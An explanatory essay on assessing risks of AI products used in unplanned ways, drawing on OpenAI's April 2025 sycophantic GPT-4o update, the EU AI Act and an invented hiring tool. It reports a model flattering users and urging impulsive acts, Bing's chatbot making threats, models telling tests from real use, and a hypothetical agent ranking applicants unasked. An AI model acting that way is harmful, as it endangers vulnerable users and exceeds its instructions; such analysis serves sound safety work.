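# Assessing the risks of AI products in uses and settings their developers did not anticipate

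## Unplanned uses and settings, and the terms used to assess them

Assessing the risks of an AI product means finding out how it could hurt people, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The assessor usually starts with a plan of who will use the product, for what, and under what conditions. But people also use products in ways the plan didn't cover. They start using a chatbot for homework or email and later confide in it, or an employer uses a hiring tool to evaluate existing staff. Anyone who looked could have found some of the resulting harms before release. Much of the difficulty lies in distinguishing these from the harms nobody could have found.

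OpenAI's update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is unusually well documented because the company published a post-mortem. On Thursday 24 April it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

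OpenAI's release process had four kinds of check. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test material, measured qualities such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. In-house experts talked to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

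The offline results looked good and the A/B users liked the model. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the release process. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway based on the user data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that the testers had opened a discussion channel about the flattery, and that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

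Software developer Simon Willison considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares OpenAI's title). That seems right, but the A/B test was also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test then measured the same kind of ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign of premature release, though running the same tests for more weeks would probably have produced the same good results.

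Near the end of its account, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before, and that "this wasn't a primary focus". That admission is more relevant to unplanned uses than the training error is.

It is hard to say how much harm the April version did. It was in full use for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases did not all involve the same update, and the version OpenAI restored was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

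### Five ways that use departs from the plan

The April case mainly involves a new purpose. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) covers a study which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Requests for life advice make up about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times obtained in November 2026, as reported in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). Nearly half of those requests concern relationships, a figure also reported in Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026). A year earlier, a Washington Post analysis had found that about 10% of chats were about emotions, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*.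 The two categories differ, so comparing these percentages does not prove growth.

A product can reach a new group of users while its purpose stays the same. Most people found the April flattery annoying or funny, but mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5 to 15% of the population.

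The place or workflow can change too. Faisal mentions a psychotherapist in Portugal who uploads transcripts of client sessions to ChatGPT to review her own work. Asking a chatbot for comments on a text is a very common use, but these transcripts contain what clients told her in confidence, and the clients are not users of the product.

An AI product may also be connected to another system. In 2023 Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the resulting chatbot made threatening comments and told a Times columnist that it loved him.

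Growth in scale is the easiest departure to overlook, because individual conversations need not change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those rates amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. At the same rates, a product with 10,000 weekly users would have seven showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its provider might never hear of them. These figures count people who show signs of distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers substantially.

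### Foreseen, missed and unforeseeable uses

What an assessor can do about a departure depends on what the provider could have known before release. Three classes cover the possibilities:

- Foreseen uses: the provider identified the use and took it into the assessment.
- Foreseeable but missed uses: the provider could reasonably have found the use, and the assessment left it out.
- Unforeseeable uses: nobody could reasonably have predicted the use from what people knew at the time.

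EU law draws its own line around "reasonably foreseeable misuse", with consequences for what a provider must assess.

OpenAI foresaw that people would ask ChatGPT for help in hurting others, and its blocking tests mostly covered such requests. It missed emotional reliance, which was foreseeable from evidence going back to 2020. At that time Replika, an app for creating AI companions, ran on OpenAI's language model through an API, which lets other developers' software use the model. Distraught Replika users were writing in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tried the model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only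 foreseeable, it was foreseen".

There was fresher evidence as well. On 21 March 2025, five weeks before the update, the company and the MIT Media Lab published OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (That does not settle whether heavy use made people worse or whether people who were already struggling used it more.)

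By Krueger's account, this use was foreseen. It is more practical to class it as missed, because the classification depends on what the assessment of a particular release contained. What a few researchers knew in 2020 had not led to a release test for emotional reliance by April 2025. OpenAI may well be right that such use was rarer a year earlier, but an assessment should still list a rare use, even if it ranks it lower.

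Developers can take a long time to account for a use they missed. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In May 2026 it described safeguards for danger that becomes clear only over time, which at that point covered self-harm and harm to others. Faisal reports that in November 2026, about nineteen months after the update, the company told the Times it was still working on an evaluation of how ChatGPT answers difficult questions about relationships.

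Clear examples of unforeseeable use are hard to find, partly because almost any use looks obvious once it has happened. The better candidates depend on something that did not exist at release, such as another company's later product that someone connects to the first. No search before release will find these uses, but it helps to monitor the product in use and to be able to withdraw it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI took about two days to recognise a problem with an update and one more to undo the update. Once one provider has seen an unforeseen use, every provider of a similar product can foresee it.

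### Why general-purpose products make this harder

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, and notes that developers frequently adapt them to particular fields. Users can give such a product a new purpose by typing a sentence, without buying a new version or altering the software, so the provider has no natural point at which to check what has changed.

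The number of possible situations also multiplies. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 20 common purposes, 10 groups of users who differ in ways that matter, 10 workflows and 5 systems it might connect to, which makes 10,000 combinations. A provider that tests 200 of them has covered 2%. A sensible person could describe what might go wrong in most of the others if asked, but these uses are missed because nobody asks about them.

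Unforeseeable uses also multiply because the product and its surroundings keep changing after release. Outside developers build on the model, and the company that made it may update it often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of launching it there. The mix of uses changes as well. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). A test suite that matched the earlier mix would fit the current one badly. Testing before release has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues note that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

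OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly said that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". But a company that runs a chatbot with that many users on its own servers also has extensive records of how people use it, unlike the maker of a kitchen knife. The company therefore has a weaker claim that a use was unforeseeable. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

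### From hazard to harm

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from product safety. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, adapts this vocabulary to AI. The standard supports the EU's AI Act and is therefore relevant to conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements.

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the product under its own authority. This definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the Portuguese psychotherapist is a deployer but someone who chats with ChatGPT at home about a break-up is not. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, technical documentation and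 sales material. A careless advertisement can therefore widen the intended purpose.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A hazardous situation is a set of circumstances that exposes people to the hazard. For example, a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily is a hazard, even when the user only wants a cover letter polished. A hazardous situation arises when a person in the early days of a manic episode spends several nights telling the chatbot about an invention they believe will change the world. The chatbot calls the idea brilliant every time, and the harm is that the person stops sleeping and ends up in hospital.

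In this example, the unplanned use exposed a person to a hazard the product already had, without adding a new one. An assessor who asks only what could go wrong with cover letters will see the same trait and dismiss it as a matter of tone.

Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The probability has two factors:

P(harm) = P(hazardous situation) × P(harm, given the hazardous situation)

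The first factor is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second is an invented figure, that 1 in 100 of those users comes to serious harm because of the chatbot's agreement. Multiplying the two (0.0007 × 0.01) gives 7 in a million users per week, or 5,600 people if there are 800 million users.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken measures to reduce it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 changes cut undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a 39% reduction. If harm fell in proportion to undesirable responses, which nobody has shown, the 5,600 would become 1,960 with the 65% reduction and about 3,400 with the 39% reduction. The changes affect only the second factor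 and do not reduce the number of people in a vulnerable state who open the chatbot, which grows as more people use the product.

### An invented product: the applicant-ranking tool

ChatGPT is too large and unusual to work through step by step, so the example here is a smaller, invented product with invented numbers. A software company sells a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs in one country. The tool reads each applicant's application form and CV and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. The company trained it on 40,000 past applications, all in one language, to predict whether a person would still be in the job six months after starting. According to the instructions, a recruiter uses the ranking to decide which applications to read first, and a person decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider, and the warehouse firms that buy the tool are its deployers.

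A warehouse firm then uses the tool in a way the plan did not include. It has to cut staff, so it runs its current employees' old applications through the tool and selects those with the lowest scores for redundancy. Both the purpose and the population have changed. The employees have already shown how they do the job, and they stand to lose their income, whereas applicants stood to miss an interview.

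Next, the provider's sales department sells the tool, with translated menus, to a firm whose applicants write in another language. The firm uses it for the purpose stated in the instructions, but the model was not trained on applications in that language, so a low score may reflect the wording rather than anything about the worker.

In the last case, a landlord gets hold of a login and tries the tool on people who want to rent a flat, pasting their letters into the CV field. The tool returns a score between 0 and 100, as it does for any text.

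## Deciding which uses count as reasonably foreseeable

A landlord who scores would-be tenants with a hiring tool is using it in a way its provider never planned for. Whether the provider should have planned for this is partly a legal question. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include hiring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

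The invented applicant-ranking tool is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and predicting from a CV whether someone will stay in a job for six months is profiling. The provider therefore can't claim the exemption on the grounds that the tool only sets the order in which a recruiter reads CVs.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, amended the Act in July and postponed the high-risk rules. For hiring tools, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The regulation did not change the definitions of purpose and misuse or the article on risk management, which still have their 2024 wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

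### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Engineers, lawyers and salespeople write these documents, often without reading each other's. The Act does not rank the documents, so a promise in a brochure counts as much as a limit in the manual.

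Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a product's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the product's interaction with other systems, whether or not they use AI. The word "may" sets a low threshold, so even a rare use can be foreseeable. Its rarity lowers the estimate of the risk, but the use still belongs in the assessment.

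The Act's preamble uses a narrower phrase. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, providers should cover uses they can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics of the particular system. Suppose a week of interviews with ten warehouse managers would have shown that several wanted scores for their existing staff. That use was reasonably foreseeable, though perhaps not "readily predictable" without the interviews. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so a provider that relies on this one to skip the interviews is taking a risk.

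### What Article 9 requires

Article 9(2) describes risk management as a process that runs for as long as the system exists. It has four steps:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from the intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from post-market monitoring;
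- (d) adopt measures against the risks identified under (a).

(The draft standard prEN 18228 turns these steps into a process with records.)

Providers have only a weak argument that they may estimate the risks of misuse without reducing them. The argument is that only step (b) mentions misuse, and that the measures in (d) address only the risks identified in (a). But nobody can estimate a risk without first identifying it, and Schuett (2023) concluded in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the draft law, that providers must list the foreseeable misuses at the start. Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from the whole of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible. Article 13 requires the instructions to disclose foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to limit the harm from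 it.

The distinction between purpose and misuse still affects how much the provider has to do. Article 9 requires tests that show consistent performance for the intended purpose, and Article 10 requires data that represent the people on whom the system is meant to be used. For the ranking tool, that means data on applicants. If redundancy selection is misuse, the provider must estimate the harm, warn about it and make feasible design changes, but it does not have to collect data on people who have worked in a warehouse for five years. Recital 65 adds that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require additional training of the system, although it encourages providers to consider it. Providers can also use simpler measures, such as checking what users enter.

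Step (c) has no foreseeability test. Schuett points out that it covers even unforeseeable misuse once the provider has data showing that it exists. The landlord's use therefore belongs in the assessment from the day the provider learns about it, even if no one could have predicted it at release.

Article 9(3) limits the risks covered to those the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or "adequate technical information". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added this limit, and Schuett saw it as reducing providers' responsibility compared with the Commission's original proposal. It excludes less than it seems to, because a sentence in the instructions counts as technical information. If a warning would make warehouse firms less likely to use the scores for redundancies, the risk of that use is covered. A firm's decision to cut jobs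 in the first place is not, because nothing in the tool affects it.

The limit creates two problems. A provider can't know whether it could reduce a risk until it has analysed that risk, so it can rule the risk out on this ground only after the analysis. On a literal reading, the limit also excludes from Article 9 any severe risk that no design or warning can reduce. A careful assessor would still record such a risk, because it may be the best reason not to release the product.

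Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system, in view of its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, whether or not they use the system themselves. Teenagers won't operate the ranking tool, but 17-year-olds apply for summer jobs in warehouses and have almost no work history for it to assess. People with long gaps in their CVs because of illness are in a similar position. Step (b) covers minors who ignore terms that exclude them, because this is foreseeable misuse. A provider with such terms might otherwise think it has nothing to consider, since Article 9(9) refers only to the intended purpose.

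### What makes a use foreseeable

The Act has no test for when a risk is known or foreseeable, so Schuett proposes one. A risk is known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, and the organisation could have found this out with reasonable effort. An entry in a public incident database or a widely reported case is enough. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not happened yet but someone can already identify the risk. Schuett's rule of thumb is that providers should make more effort to identify risks when the potential harm is greater, so it should be extremely difficult for a provider to argue that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

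This is a sensible way to divide limited time, but it is slightly circular, because the provider needs some idea of the harm to know how hard to search for it. It helps to start from what the output will be used to decide. Software whose scores could cause someone to lose a job warrants a longer search than software that sorts holiday photos.

People's habits are often the best evidence of how they will use a product. One habit is relying too much on a system's output, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of this "automation bias". A provider of a tool that ranks job applicants therefore can't claim it was unforeseeable that busy recruiters would stop reading after the first 20 names. People also find new uses for tools they have already paid for.

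Existing products show how people will use similar new ones. Replika users' reliance on their AI companions in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, was evidence that people would rely on ChatGPT in the same way. The same applies to older software: if firms already export applicants' test results to a spreadsheet and delete everyone below a cutoff score, they will do the same with AI scores.

A provider can hardly deny that it foresaw a use it advertised. If a salesperson tells a customer that the tool "works for your whole workforce", the provider has foreseen its use on current staff and may have made that use part of the tool's intended purpose.

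Technical ease alone is weak evidence that a use was reasonably foreseeable. The ranking tool returns a score for any text, which makes the landlord's use possible. But a chatbot can be used for almost anything, and if possibility were enough, almost any use of it would be foreseeable. Ease matters more if somebody also has a reason to use the product that way, or if the provider could have blocked the use with little effort.

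Past incidents are the hardest evidence to dispute, but the record of them is incomplete, especially for harms that the people affected don't notice. A job applicant who is denied an interview because of an AI product's score seldom learns that the score was the reason, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the product is harmless.

To combine these kinds of evidence, an assessor can ask who would use the product this way, why they would want to, and how they would get access. The use is reasonably foreseeable if all three answers are ordinary, even if no incident has occurred, and probably isn't if any answer requires a strange coincidence. The assessor should record the answers and the date, because a use that needed a coincidence at release may be routine a year later.

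### Foreseeable misuse in product liability

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, before any harm occurs. Product liability law determines who pays after someone is harmed. It covers far more products, and courts have debated foreseeable misuse under it for decades.

*Evans v. General Motors* (1966) concerned a driver who died after another car hit their Chevrolet from the side. A US federal appeals court decided that General Motors had no duty to make the car safer in a crash, because a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. Two years later, another appeals court rejected this reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors*, where a head-on crash had pushed a Corvair's steering mechanism into the driver's head. It held that the manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit crash injuries, because crashes are a predictable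 result of driving even though they are not its purpose. The court that decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977.

US product liability law is mostly set by the states and varies among them. An influential summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, either instead or as well. Sellers do not have to guard against every conceivable abuse. Like the limit in Article 9(3), the alternative-design requirement depends on what the maker could have done about the risk. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed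 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, but only to the extent that they concerned the design of the company's app.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it, and its ability to keep learning. The directive's preamble counts misuse as foreseeable use if it "is not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives as examples a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children.

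Under the directive, a contract cannot exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and according to the preamble, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is much stricter than whether the company's own staff had thought of the defect. If the manufacturer still controls the product through updates, knowledge gained after release counts too.

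The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. A chatbot user who ends up in hospital after a manic episode could therefore have a claim, even if the chatbot is not high-risk and its provider has no duties under Article 9. A warehouse worker who loses a job because of a low score could not claim for lost wages, because the directive excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. They would have to rely on employment and equality law. An assessment limited to the harms the directive covers would miss most of those a hiring tool can cause, and limiting it to the products the AI Act lists as high-risk would leave out most chatbots.

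### Narrow purposes and disclaimers

Many duties under the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, so a provider gains by keeping that purpose narrow. Within the high-risk class, a narrow purpose means fewer tests and less data, but the provider gains more by staying out of the class. Article 6 classifies systems by what the provider intends, so a provider whose stated purpose avoids every use in Annex III has no duties under Article 9, including the duty to consider foreseeable misuse. Changing a purpose statement is easier than the "risk hacking" that Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, in which providers adjust measurable features of a system or the method of calculation to end up in a lower class.

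There is still a good case for letting providers set limits. A company that has tested its tool only on warehouse applicants ought to tell its customers so, but it has little reason to if the law ignores the limit. Customers also know how they use the product, which the provider often can't see. Schuett argues that excluding unforeseeable misuse makes providers responsible only for risks they can control and gives them legal certainty.

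Excluding a use only in the terms of service may not be enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover providers that present a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service will not help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

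The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk. It says this "may set a high bar", since many providers of general-purpose products mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing. That bar seems fair, because a company that advertises its assistant to recruiters has decided to sell a recruitment tool.

The draft's legal reasoning is less tidy. It explains that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, then two paragraphs later uses foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes. A provider could object that the Commission has moved a concept from Article 9 into Article 6, where Parliament and the Council did not put it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt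 (2026) welcome the draft's clarity but say it is unsettled whether a provider's own account of the intended use is enough to avoid the high-risk class, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the system.

Known behaviour therefore matters less in deciding whether a system is high-risk than in deciding what its provider must do once it is. The provider of a high-risk system must deal with foreseeable uses, regardless of the manual's instructions. But a provider that excludes hiring from all its documents and advertisements may well avoid the high-risk classification, even if it knows that some customers use the system to rank applicants.

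### Assistants and agents with almost no fixed purpose

A hypothetical general-purpose assistant has 10 million weekly users. Its provider never mentions recruitment in its marketing and forbids it in the terms of use. According to usage records, 0.1% of users paste in CVs and ask for a ranking. If each of these 10,000 people ranks 50 applicants a week, the assistant affects half a million applicants a week, more than most specialised hiring tools would reach.

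As the draft guidelines are worded, this provider has a decent argument that its assistant is not high-risk. The opposing argument is that the assistant fluently ranks applicants whenever anyone asks, so its behaviour contradicts the terms. The draft lists instructions, contracts, policies, marketing and technical documentation among the materials that define a purpose, but it omits the product's own responses, which it probably should include. A refusal to rank applicants, or at least a warning that the provider has not tested the assistant for this, is much better evidence of a real limit than a clause few people read. However, the same refusal would also block a student who wants help comparing two sample CVs.

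Foreseeable uses are even harder to identify for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Suppose a warehouse manager tells an agent to "fill the three vacancies on the night shift". The agent reads 300 applications, ranks them and invites five people to interviews, although the manager never asked for a ranking. The definition of misuse refers to human behaviour and to interaction with other systems, so it is hard to apply when the system itself chooses a high-risk step towards an innocent goal. The sensible answer is to treat the instruction as the foreseeable behaviour, since people will ask agents to fill vacancies, and then to work out which steps the agent is likely to take.

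Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how much detail such a forecast needs. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business in its office, where employees talked Claude into steep discounts. An improved version did much better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. After the first trial, anyone could have predicted that people in another office would try to talk the agent into bad deals, even though nobody could have predicted the fish. That prediction is specific enough to justify a spending limit.

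A disclaimer can benefit the provider of a general-purpose system when others build on it. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and under the 2026 amendments the original provider must supply that company with technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, this duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system in this way. The disclaimer may discourage some adaptations, but when it doesn't, the new provider has to assess a high-risk product without the information it most needs.

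### The purpose and later uses of the applicant-ranking tool

The provider of the invented ranking tool could describe its purpose like this:

> The tool uses AI to help companies make better decisions about people. It fits any workforce and any HR process. Customers must not use it for high-risk purposes.

This is a poor statement. Ranking applicants is itself a high-risk purpose, so the last sentence forbids the only thing the tool does. "Any HR process" takes in redundancies and promotions, and "any workforce" takes in languages that the model has never seen. The provider would have to test the tool and gather representative data for all of them. A better version runs:

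> The tool helps recruiters at warehouse firms in one country decide which applications for warehouse jobs to read first. It scores each applicant's form and CV, written in the country's main language, from 0 to 100 according to how likely the applicant is to still be in the job after six months. Recruiters also read applications with low scores, and a person decides whom to interview. We have not tested the tool on current employees, other jobs or other languages. Customers must not use scores to reject applicants automatically or to decide on dismissal, promotion or pay.

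This version specifies the users, the people they score, the input, what the output means and the decision it supports. It also states what the provider has not tested, which helps a customer more than a general ban would. It works only if the sales department uses the same text.

The provider's sales department sold the tool to a firm whose applicants use another language. The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) includes sales statements, so selling the tool for these applicants made this use part of its intended purpose, not misuse. The provider therefore owes them the full assessment, with tests and data in their language, and should withdraw the offer until it has those tests and data.

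Using a hiring tool to choose staff for redundancy is reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manager under pressure to cut jobs with a list that looks objective already has a login, and the old applications are on file. Annex III of the EU AI Act also includes systems for decisions on ending employment, so lawmakers had already thought of AI in this role. The provider can reduce the risk without retraining the model, for instance by blocking applications that are not for an open vacancy.

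In a fourth use, also invented, a firm links the tool to an AI agent that emails a rejection to every applicant who scores below 40, and nobody reads those applications. This is also foreseeable misuse, because the definition expressly includes interaction with other AI systems, recruiters are short of time, and a score from 0 to 100 makes it easy to set a cut-off. The provider could leave the score out of its data exports and supply only a reading order, although a determined firm would then reject the bottom half of the list.

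The landlord's use was probably not reasonably foreseeable at release. Although landlords want to rank tenants, the provider sells only to warehouse firms, has never advertised the tool for housing, and has no reason to expect a landlord to obtain somebody else's login. But people share passwords and the tool accepts any text, so it is foreseeable that someone outside the customer's firm will enter text that is not a job application. The provider should assess that broader misuse. A second login step and a check that the text is a CV would stop most landlords, even if the provider had never considered them.

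## What the assessment process and its records must contain

Once a provider knows which uses to consider, it has to assess them and record the results so that others can check them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act lists the steps but gives little detail on how to carry them out. That detail is supposed to come from prEN 18228, a 71-page draft standard on risk management that CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent out for comment in May 2026.

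The draft's definition of the risk management file, the set of records and other documents that the process produces, comes from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Under ISO 14971, a reader must be able to trace each hazard through the file, from the first analysis to the evidence that the measures against it work. A quick way to judge a file is to pick one hazard and try to trace it. If nobody tested a measure against that hazard, the file is incomplete.

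### Status of the draft

prEN 18228 is still a draft, so following it does not yet give a presumption that a product meets the law. National standards bodies are collecting comments on it in the enquiry stage. The Finnish body, SFS (2026), took comments from 10 May to 9 July, and people in Germany could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft from 11 September to 11 November. DIN's September edition, *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), adds a German translation but has the same designation as the May text, so the draft does not appear to have changed between May and September. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027.

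The final version of prEN 18228 could be very close to the draft. CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on an AI standard if the enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry goes badly, the text will change more. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a companion standard on quality management failed its first enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It still became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. With a similar delay, prEN 18228 would still be ready before the rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027.

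The May draft of prEN 18228 incorporates only one other standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ETUC describes a separate draft standard on bias, prEN 18283. A provider of a hiring tool could follow every required reference in prEN 18228 without reaching the bias standard, so it should add that standard to its plan itself.

Outsiders have trouble following any of this because drafts in progress are confidential and the German edition costs at least €173.40. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

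### Plan, people and criteria

The risk management plan is a good first record. A useful plan gives the product version, the uses in scope, the methods, the timetable and the people involved. It also has a date, because much of what follows is less useful if someone wrote it after seeing the results.

The draft covers management's responsibilities and the competence of staff before the plan. It makes management responsible for the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, which is sensible because a tester shouldn't have to decide alone how much discrimination a company will tolerate. The records from these steps are a signed policy, a list of roles and evidence that the people in those roles are qualified. For a hiring tool, the team needs somebody who knows discrimination law and somebody who has recruited for a warehouse.

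The provider must also set its criteria for acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires these criteria to be objective but does not set an acceptable level of risk itself. It defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Two providers of similar tools can therefore choose different limits and both follow the standard.

The draft has good reason not to set a single limit, since it covers everything from exam software to medical devices and any one limit would be wrong for most of them. But the provider profits from a lenient limit and has no standard reference for society's values. The draft partly addresses this with an annex on objective evidence for the criteria, meaning data from observation, measurement or tests. Its notes also recommend consulting affected people when setting the criteria. Reasonable evidence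 for a hiring tool would include the legal limits, the error rate of recruiters who work without the tool, and the views of applicants.

A criterion is objective if two people with the same results would reach the same verdict. "Unfair rankings must be rare" is not objective. A better criterion would be that, among applicants who would stay for six months, those with a year's gap in their CV reach the top half of the list at least 90% as often as those without a gap (the 90% is an invented figure). If OpenAI had set a limit on flattery before its April 2025 update, its testers' feeling that the model was "off" might have counted for more against the favorable user data.

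### From the purpose to an estimate

Risk analysis starts with the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the draft's notes, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and the provider must consider all types of relevant users. The record consists of a purpose statement and a list of misuses. The list should also include uses the provider considered and ruled out, with the reason and the date, because a later reader will otherwise assume nobody thought of them.

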